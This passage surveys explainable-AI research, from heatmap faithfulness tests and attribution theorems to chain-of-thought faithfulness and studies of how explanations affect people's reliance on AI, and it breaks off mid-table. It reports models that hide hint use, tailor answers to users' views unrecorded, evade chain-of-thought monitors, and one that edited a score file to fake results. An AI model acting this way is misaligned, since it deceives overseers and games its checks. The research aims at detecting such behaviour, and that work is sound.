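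The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the app's developers choose a dark mole with a regular border as the baseline, the woman's mole differs from it only in its border, so the border gets 0.60 and the colour gets nothing. If they instead use a set of moles with regular borders, half of them pale and half dark, the border gets 0.50 and the colour 0.15. Each figure is correct for its baseline, so a display that omits the baseline leaves out part of the explanation.

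### Deleting and restoring parts of the photo

For a real network nobody has a correct heatmap to compare with, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. The most popular tests are *deletion* and *insertion*, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) traces to work by Petsiuk and colleagues in 2018. A tester ranks the $d$ patches of the photo by their attributions. In the deletion test, she replaces the top patch with something uninformative, such as a blur, then the top two, and so on, and records the score each time. In the insertion test, she starts from a completely blurred photo and restores the patches in the same order. If $x^{-k}$ is the photo without its top $k$ patches and $\bar{x}^{+k}$ is the blurred photo with only those patches restored, then

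$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x^{-k}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(\bar{x}^{+k}).$$

The deletion and insertion figures are the areas under the two curves. If the ranking is faithful, the score should drop sharply early in the deletion test and recover early in the insertion test, so a low deletion figure and a high insertion figure are good.

In the two-feature app, ranking the border first gives a deletion figure of (0.20 + 0.10)/2 = 0.15 and an insertion figure of (0.30 + 0.80)/2 = 0.55. Ranking the colour first gives 0.20 and 0.50, which is worse on both tests. But the tests use only the order of the features, so attributions of 0.69 and 0.01 would score the same as 0.40 and 0.30.

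In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026), Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues ran these tests on a small network that sorts close-up pictures of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. The network classified only 66.8% of the 2,004 test pictures correctly. The researchers compared 67 variants of simple heatmap methods, dividing each picture into 196 patches and replacing them with a blurred version. They combined deletion, insertion and a related measure into one fidelity score between 0 and 1.

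Class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, scored 0.94 for fidelity. When the team shrank such a map to a single value for the whole picture, its fidelity fell to 0.05, but it scored a perfect 1.000 for stability, which measures how little a heatmap changes when someone shifts the picture slightly and adds noise. A blank map is perfectly stable, so stability is worth little without fidelity. Different variants scored best on the two main fidelity tests, deletion and insertion, and no dermatologist looked at the heatmaps.

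### Why researchers dispute these tests

Some faithfulness tests blur parts of an image and check whether the network's score drops. If a third of a mole is blurred out, the score may drop because the blurred patches contained the evidence, or because the image no longer resembles the ordinary photographs the network was trained on. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, treats this ambiguity as the basic weakness of such tests. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd heatmap that beat leading methods on existing faithfulness measures.

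The choice of replacement also affects the results. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using replacements such as black pixels, noise and local averages. The ranking of the methods changed a great deal with the replacement. Insertion rankings were steadier, but they found that 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from anything in the training data, and concluded that this steadiness was not a sign of reliability.

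They also proved that the problem arises even for a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the score by $w_ix_i$, while adding random noise to it changes the score in proportion to $w_i$ alone. Methods that report $w_ix_i$ for a linear model, such as integrated gradients, therefore do best in the deletion test when features are set to zero, and plain gradients do best when noise is added. Someone has to decide what "removing" a feature means before any test can show which method is more faithful.

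A good replacement would remove information without making the picture strange, but none of the existing ones that Picard and colleagues tried did both. For each network, they generated a replacement image that produces almost no activation in the network's second-to-last layer, and they report that this improves the trade-off between the two goals. An older remedy, Remove and Retrain, deletes the supposedly important features from the training data and trains the model again. This makes the altered pictures familiar to the network, but the tester is then examining a new network instead of the one in the app. She also needs the training data, which an outsider rarely has.

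*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that "faithfulness" covers several measures that are not equivalent. One of them checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and the baseline score. Shapley values pass this check by construction, so passing it is not evidence that they describe the model well in any other respect.

The newest approach is to optimise explanations directly for a faithfulness test. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to produce heatmaps that maximise the area under the insertion curve. They report that it is fast and, on average, scores better on faithfulness than competing methods. But once a network has been optimised for the insertion test, a high insertion score is no longer independent evidence that its heatmaps are right. Møller and colleagues partly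 address this problem by reporting good results on other measures, including the randomisation check described below. Durán and Jongsma's objection still applies, because the second network is also opaque.

### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

Another test checks whether the explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image classifiers, including Inception v3, a large network for recognising everyday objects. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds or moles, so a faithful heatmap should change beyond recognition.

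Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the team scrambled the network. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was scrambled, as did those from guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The unchanged heatmaps looked convincing because they traced outlines, but the team showed that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces strikingly similar pictures.

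Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. When the calculation took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the label, the rank correlation between the attributions before and after scrambling fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But people looking at the heatmap could still make out the bird after several rounds of scrambling. The method multiplies gradients by the picture's own pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the heatmap whatever the network does. A user who trusts a heatmap of her mole because it follows the mole's outline may be mistaking features of the picture for evidence of how the network classified it.

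In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as relevant, although the network had learned nothing about what distinguishes a 0 from other digits.

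*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these checks depends on the pictures used. If a photo contains one prominent object, a trained and a random network may both respond to its edges, so similar heatmaps prove little. The study therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and produced a different heatmap for the random one, so it passed. The 2018 results still stand, since the original heatmaps did survive scrambling, but a method that fails the check on one set of pictures may still be useful on others.

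A method can also pass the randomisation checks while misrepresenting the model's calculation, because any heatmap that changes with the weights will pass. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that the methods that failed these checks had done very well on other measures, so success on other tests doesn't guarantee a pass.

### Different methods, different answers

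Running several methods and believing what they have in common may not avoid the problem, because the methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against the outcome, but not when only the numbers differed.

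The researchers then measured disagreement among six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. One dataset described 4,937 American defendants by seven features, with labels from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank high the features that the other ranked low. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs put the same word at the same rank for fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words.

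For photographs, how closely two explanation methods agreed depended on whether they worked with patches or pixels. LIME and SHAP, which used patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, used pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Some of the apparent disagreement between explanation methods arises because they measure different things. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs did not agree with each other. Picard and colleagues' proof for linear models groups the methods in the same way. Gradients measure the effect of a small change to the current input, while integrated gradients measure a feature's contribution relative to a baseline. A mole's colour can easily score high on one and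 low on the other.

Practitioners rarely resolve disagreements between explanations by considering which question they need answered. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of responses either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know. SHAP was an especially popular choice.

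Counterfactual explanations, which identify changes to the input that would have changed the model's decision, differ just as much between algorithms. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou use a range of algorithms to generate counterfactuals for one applicant whom a model refused credit. One algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account. Another left the bank account unchanged and raised the applicant's other investments from 0 to 24. One changed all fourteen features, including the applicant's sex, and one found no counterfactual.

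These answers do not contradict each other, because several different changes can each flip the same decision. Anyone can check a counterfactual by submitting the altered application to the model. But an applicant who receives one true counterfactual may take it for the only reason. Goethals and colleagues show that switching algorithms can bring any feature into the explanation, which gives a dishonest provider considerable freedom to choose which reason to present.

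Another response is to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the goals of training, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This changes the model as well as its explanations. The new model may well be easier to describe, but two methods can agree and both leave out the same thing. In the two-feature example, several Shapley programs would all return 0.40 and 0.30 without showing the interaction.

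### What attributions cannot settle

Bilodeau and colleagues turned this kind of example into a theorem, published in PNAS in 2024. It covers attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and *linearity*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity requires that if a model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if it were the only one.

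Suppose someone looks at an attribution and guesses whether the score would rise or fall if a feature increased a little. Let the sensitivity and specificity of her guessing rule be its success rates in the two cases, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss meets the bound, so no rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee better results. The same limit applies to rules for guessing whether the model responds to the feature at all.

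The proof is easiest to see with an app that scores moles only by how irregular their border is. The woman's attribution is then her score minus the average score of the reference moles. Around her value, the score could rise with irregularity in one version of the app and fall in another. Since the average also depends on moles very unlike hers, a developer could adjust the scores of those moles until both versions give her the same attribution. She therefore can't tell from the attribution whether a slightly more regular border would have helped.

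The theorem assumes that some reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood and that the type of model is flexible enough to bend in this way. Neural networks are, unlike linear models, for which the standard methods give correct answers. The result is also about the worst case. Someone who knows that her model behaves simply near the mole in question can do better than chance, and the theorem does not show that any particular SHAP value is miscalculated.

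Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks have the same problem by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded the model's output, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

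The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it seems, because the "features" were single pixels. The experiment did not test whether heatmaps can predict the effect of changing a whole region, such as the border of a mole. A patient wants to know about regions like that.

Their alternative is to decide what one wants to know and then query the model directly. Suppose the score can never change faster than a feature does, and one wants to know whether changing the feature by up to 5% moves the score by more than 1%. For one feature, five random queries detect such a response more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. Ten features that may act together require about 20,000 queries. This is slow but comes with a guarantee. The mole app's owner could do the same by submitting photos edited to give the mole a smoother border, if she had a way to make realistic ones.

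Even a faithful explanation may no longer hold after the model is retrained. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider features that carry much the same information, such as a loan applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. If a developer retrains the model from a different random starting point, it may switch which of the two it relies on more, and the explanation would then rank them in the opposite order. They report this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

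The paper, a preprint by independent researchers, misdescribes Bilodeau's theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP has both. Its point about retraining doesn't depend on that error. Still, each ranking may be perfectly faithful to its own model, so the flip is not evidence that the attribution method failed. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models. The average is a more stable guide to what the data support, but it no longer explains the one model that labelled the woman's mole.

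### Using an interpretable model instead

In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation from a separate program cannot be completely faithful to the original model. If it reproduced everything the model computed, it would be the same model, and nobody would need both. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users can't tell which ones those are. She adds that heatmaps often show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the heatmaps for labeling the same photo "husky" and "flute" are nearly identical.

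The argument about 90% agreement is strongest against methods like LIME, which substitute a simpler model for the real one. It is weaker against explanations that answer a narrow question. A counterfactual checked by running the model is correct about that one change. A Shapley value can also be correct about the model, but it misleads people who infer things from it that it does not imply. Rudin could reply that users will always make such inferences, and the behavior of the data scientists in the disagreement study gives that reply some support.

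Rudin's proposal would lead to deaths or financial losses if interpretable models were less accurate. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data in tables where the columns already mean something. In her best-known example, a list of three rules using only age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial tool. She expects such results more generally because, when many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. She accepts that finding the simple model can take a lot of computing and expert work.

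Researchers who study explanation methods often hold that opaque models are more accurate than interpretable ones. Krishna and colleagues write that complex models such as deep neural networks often achieve higher accuracy, and Goethals and colleagues say people use opaque models because they predict better. Neither paper measures the difference, and the empirical studies Buijsman cites found no clear trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. So when the data are tables of meaningful features, a provider who claims that only an opaque model is accurate enough should have to show how the two kinds of model compare.

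Photographs are harder, because a single pixel means nothing on its own and no one can write a short list of rules about pixels. In 2019 Rudin and colleagues built a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photo with stored parts of training photos and adding up the similarities to get a score. Its accuracy was within a few percentage points of that of ordinary networks. The comparisons are part of the calculation, so they are faithful to it in a way that a heatmap added afterwards may not be. But the network measures similarity with the same kind of opaque filters as any other network, and a user of a similar network for skin cancer who sees that her mole resembles a stored melanoma may not be able to tell how.

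A developer could also split the mole app into two parts. A network would judge features such as whether the border is irregular or the colour is uneven, and a published checklist would turn those judgements into a label. The woman could then see that the app flagged her mole because of its border and colour, and she or her doctor could look at the mole and disagree about the border. How the network judged the border would remain opaque. The checklist would also ignore any sign of cancer that isn't on it, including signs that an unrestricted network might have picked up. Someone would have to test both versions on the same photographs to find out how many melanomas the app would miss as a result.

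## Reasons that a language model gives for its own output

Language models can explain their outputs in ordinary sentences. Suppose the mole app sends the woman's photo to a language model that accepts pictures, and the model replies, "Suspicious, because the border is irregular and the colour is uneven." She can understand this more easily than a heatmap. But the same opaque model generated both the label and the reasons, and nothing in the sentence shows that the border or the colour affected the label.

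### Reasons written before the answer and after it

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and computes each one from all the text before it, including its own earlier output. *Reasoning models* write out their working, usually called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This working can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input.

The model still has the photo, so its answer need not depend on the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways the text can fail to show how the model reached its answer. The photo may already have determined the label, so the model only writes reasons to fit it. The model may need the extra computation that comes with generating more tokens, while the words do not reflect that computation. Or the exact wording may carry information that a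 human reader can't see, which researchers call steganography.

If the woman gets the label first and then asks for reasons, the reasons cannot have caused the label. They may still share a cause with it, because the model can draw on the same internal states when it answers. But the model could also compose a plausible justification from the photo, the label and general medical knowledge, and so could a different model that did not produce the label.

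*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that asking a model to explain itself can make its predictions worse. It also points out that the same model may give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again, so a single run is weak evidence about whether its explanations are faithful.

### Planting a cue

Nobody knows the true reasons for most of a language model's outputs, but a tester can add a known influence to the prompt. The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the model's stated reasons mention it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023.

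*CRoS* (2026) uses a strict version of the test. The hint always suggests a wrong answer, and the testers keep only questions that the model answered correctly without it. The questions are open-ended, which makes it unlikely that the model would produce the hinted answer by chance. The score is

$$\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the text acknowledges the hint's influence}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

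If a hint changes 200 of 1,000 correct answers and the reasoning text acknowledges the hint in 50 of those cases, the score is 25%. The other 800 questions don't count, so the score doesn't mean that three quarters of all the model's reasoning is unfaithful.

The best-known results come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning texts that omitted these hints were longer than those that acknowledged them, so detail is not evidence that an account is complete. When training led models to exploit hints for higher scores, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

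Young planted the same six types of hint in 498 questions for 12 models with public weights. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates from 2025 do not hold for reasoning models in general. The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

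Young's keyword search also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. He suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A more mundane explanation is that answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint. Developers also have reasons to withhold the raw reasoning text, such as preventing competitors from training their own models on it.

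### Cues that arrive through a tool

In practice, a cue may come from a document that the model looks up. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave cues about the user's own views to 15 models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. In one scenario, the model had to comment on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue revealed whether the user was liberal or conservative. The cue came either in the user's message or through a tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

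The reasoning text had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the cue, not just mention the cue. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and also when they had to infer it. When both conditions applied, DeepSeek V4 Pro at its lower effort setting followed the preference without recording the decision in about a quarter of the cases that counted.

Instructing the models to report which sources shaped their answers narrowed the reporting gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because reporting got worse for user messages. The reasoning text also did little to help detect tailored answers. GPT-5.6-Luna, another language model, detected them with an area under the ROC curve of 0.71 to 0.73, and the reasoning text contributed at most 0.02 of that.

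The mole app could have a similar problem if it looked up the woman's medical records. A doctor's old note calling the mole benign might lead the app to label it "harmless" while its stated reasons mention only border and colour. This is an extrapolation, since the study tested opinions rather than diagnoses. The study also measured what the models reported without testing whether the reasoning text caused the answer.

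### What a missing cue proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If a model did use the border and the colour, its account is incomplete but not invented. The reverse error is also possible, because a text can mention a hint that did not influence the reasoning.

This is a fair objection to calling every omission a fabrication. But the omissions still matter to a patient, because in the cases that the test counts, the model changed its answer when the hint was added. An explanation that gives two true reasons but omits the decisive one is a poor guide to why the model chose the label.

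Testers can also change the reasoning text and see how the answer responds. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the text short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same when most of the text is gone, the model did not need that text to reach it. If the answer changes, the text matters, but perhaps only because it gave the model more room to compute. Replacing the text with meaningless filler of similar length helps to test this, because an answer that stays the same did not depend on the words. If a paraphrase with the same meaning makes the model perform worse, the exact wording affected the answer in a way that readers could not see. The influence of the text on the answer varied substantially between tasks, so a good result on arithmetic is not evidence that a model's reasons about moles can be trusted.

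### Do the reasons predict the next answer?

Another drawback of cue tests is that they need models that fall for the cues. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models fall for them less and less, which leaves testers with little to measure. They instead ask whether a model's stated reasons help an observer predict its answers to similar cases.

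They gave 18 models descriptions of, for example, a patient with chest pain, and asked whether the patient had heart disease and why. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer for another real patient who differed in at most two features, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

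An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% gains 9 of the 30 available percentage points, a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. This counts in favour of stated reasons, because attributions did badly at a similar task in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, though the two experiments are too different to compare directly.

To test whether the models had drawn on private knowledge of their own workings, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, including a drop from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. A model with no access to the first one's internal states could therefore provide roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The remainder is evidence of some self-knowledge.

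Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, its answer was to swerve and kill the men.

Scores also depended heavily on the subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. An earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), also found that faithfulness depended on the model and the dataset.

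### Models that need less text

Reasoning text may be becoming less informative in the newest models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning text is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It evaded OpenAI's monitors in some tests, mostly when testers had told it to try. OpenAI found no evidence of steganography but concluded that auditors need methods besides reading the reasoning text.

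Monitors look for misconduct, while the woman wants to know why her mole got its label. The two problems are related because a model that can do more without writing anything down has less need to record its reasons. Davies and Bearman note that Astra can complete many more tasks without reasoning text than its predecessors could. According to press reports, it passes its internal states through the same layers repeatedly before producing each token, a design called a looped transformer. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that humans could not see a model's reasoning steps at all.

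Gema and colleagues suggest that when an answer doesn't require many steps, the reasoning text may serve as an optional report instead of a workspace the model needs. Labelling a mole may already be such a task. A long calculation is more likely to depend on the reasoning text than a quick judgement is.

Outsiders also have little information for judging the reasons a model gives. Davies and Bearman examined disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none of them reports faithfulness tests covering all three ways in which those reasons can mislead.

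### Comparing reports with internal states

A more direct check is to look inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool for this at Anthropic called the Jacobian lens. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the model's internal state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. For each layer they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

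the average effect of a small change in that state on the final layer, at the same token or a later one ($t' \geq t$), across 1,000 texts. Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into scores for words gives a list of words that the state disposes the model to produce, whether or not it goes on to produce them.

In one experiment, researchers asked a Claude model to pick a sport silently and then name it. The lens, which reads the model's internal states, showed "soccer" before the model answered. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby. They also asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. These edits are better evidence than a correlation because they show that both reports and answers can depend on the states that the lens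 reads.

But the patterns that the model can report make up less than a tenth of its internal activity, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). When the team removed these patterns, the model could barely do multi-step reasoning, but it still classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. If labelling a mole resembles those tasks, the model may be unable to report much of what determines the label.

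The lens can also reveal what the model leaves out. In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, the lens returned "manipulation". Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete, and in its basic form it covers only concepts that fit in a single token. It also requires the model's weights, so the app's user could not apply it to a model she accesses over the internet.

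Developers could instead train models to give better reports. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) fine-tuned models to describe what their internal features encode, how their internal states affect one another and which input tokens influenced an output. The correct answers came from existing interpretability methods. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could describe some cases they had not seen. A model generally learned to explain its own computations better than other models learned to explain them, even when the other models were more capable.

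The training can only be as good as those correct answers, and the disputes over what it means to "remove" part of a photo apply here too. Gema and colleagues also warn that models rewarded for disclosing their reasons may learn stock phrases for disclosing them.

### A poor report can be a good argument

Suppose the app writes, "This mole has grown since your photo in March." Growth may have had nothing to do with the label, in which case the sentence is false as an explanation of the model's output. But if the mole has grown and growth is a warning sign, the woman still has a reason to see a doctor. She can compare the two photos herself and look up whether growth is a warning sign. "The pigment network is regular" is much less useful to her, because she wouldn't recognise a pigment network.

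Even reasons that she can check are less useful when the label is "harmless". One true warning sign can justify a visit to the doctor, but several true reassuring signs do not rule out a worrying one that the model left out. If the old note in her records had led the model to choose that label, it could cite the mole's smooth border and even colour, both of which she could confirm, and never mention that the mole had started to bleed. A mathematical proof does not have this weakness, because a reader who has checked every step needs no further facts.

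## How trust and decisions change with and without explanations

An explanation matters to the woman with the mole mainly if it changes what she does next. Researchers have run many experiments in which people make judgements with an AI system's help, with or without explanations. People's reported trust, their reliance on the system and the accuracy of their decisions often don't change together, so a finding that explanations increase trust is weak evidence that they improve decisions.

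### People who see only the output

Users who get no explanation can still judge a system by the accuracy its provider claims and by how often it has been right in their own experience. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied both in randomised experiments with lay people. Both affected trust, and the effect of claimed accuracy depended on observed accuracy. The user of a mole app sees very little evidence of its accuracy herself, because she learns that a "harmless" label was wrong only if a doctor later examines the mole. The provider's figure may therefore go unchallenged for years.

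A more accurate system can also lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality for assessing job applications. The recruiters with the better system made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. They spent less time and effort on the applications and were more likely to accept the system's choice automatically. A dermatologist who stopped looking closely at moles would lose much more than the owner of the mole, who loses little because she wasn't good at judging them to begin with.

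Opacity makes some people reluctant to use a system. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were reluctant to use medical algorithms partly because they felt, largely mistakenly, that they understood a human doctor's decisions better. Short explanations of how the algorithm works made people more willing to use it, though this does not show that they would use it well.

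AI can also help people classify something correctly without helping them decide what to do about it. Lutton (2026) reports on a randomised study in *JAMA Dermatology* in which people tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. Those who used an AI prototype were right 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those without it. But they had no better understanding of what to do next, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to see a doctor.

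Doctors may plan to follow an AI label only when it suggests cancer. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they thought benign if an AI system labeled it malignant. But 73% said a benign label would not make them less likely to biopsy a lesion they suspected was cancer. These answers describe what doctors intend to do, and the experiments below suggest that people are not very good at resisting a wrong label once they see it.

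### Separating reliance from agreement

Counting how often people agree with an AI system doesn't show how much they rely on it, because they may have reached the same answer by themselves. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking people for an answer, showing them the advice, and then asking again. They use only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two measures:

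$$\text{share corrected} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers that people correct after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{right first answers that people keep despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

The paper calls the share of wrong answers that people correct when the AI's advice is right "relative AI reliance", and the share of right answers they keep when the advice is wrong "relative self-reliance". Someone who always copies the advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

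Suppose that users judge 200 moles before and after seeing the app's label. In 40 cases the user is wrong at first and the app is right, and users correct 30 of these, or 75%. In 10 cases the user is right and the app is wrong, and users keep 4 of their answers, or 40%. The app has helped, because users gained 30 right answers and lost 6. But if they had copied the app every time, they would have gained 40 and lost 10, which is better still. Users do better than the app only if

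$$\text{share kept} \times 10 > (1 - \text{share corrected}) \times 40.$$

Here the left side is 4 and the right side is 10. Even users who kept all ten of their right answers would have to correct more than 75% of their wrong answers to beat the app. This becomes harder as the app gets better relative to its users.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on the task in Buijsman's example, detecting fake hotel reviews. They asked 200 people to judge 16 reviews each. Half saw only the system's verdict, while the others also saw highlights on the words that LIME rated as influential. The researchers picked reviews so that the system's advice was right exactly half the time.

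The highlighting raised the share corrected from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The share kept fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. This seems to favor explanations, since people made more use of right advice without clearly falling for more wrong advice, but the experiment was too small to rule out a drop of about ten points in the share kept. Accuracy also stayed very low, at about 56% with the highlighting, when guessing would give 50%.

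Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a survey would not have shown the change in behaviour. People who trusted the system more corrected more of their wrong answers but kept fewer of their right ones. They tended to follow the advice more in general, with no sign that they were better at telling when it was right.

Confidence can change without accuracy too. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a text. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed, going from 3.66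 to 3.61. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81 even though their accuracy was no better, at 48.8%.

### Lay people judging moles

The experiment closest to the mole app appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026. The details here come from its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught 623 people without medical training the usual warning signs of melanoma, then showed each person 12 photographs and asked whether each showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. The pool of photographs was split evenly between melanomas and ordinary moles, and half of the pool showed dark skin. The AI classified ten of each person's photographs correctly and two incorrectly.

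Every participant saw the AI's label and its confidence. The researchers randomly chose whether each participant also got a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts pictures. A separate network made the diagnosis, and the researchers gave GPT-4V that network's label, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the label.

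The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their judgements without AI.

| What participants saw | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
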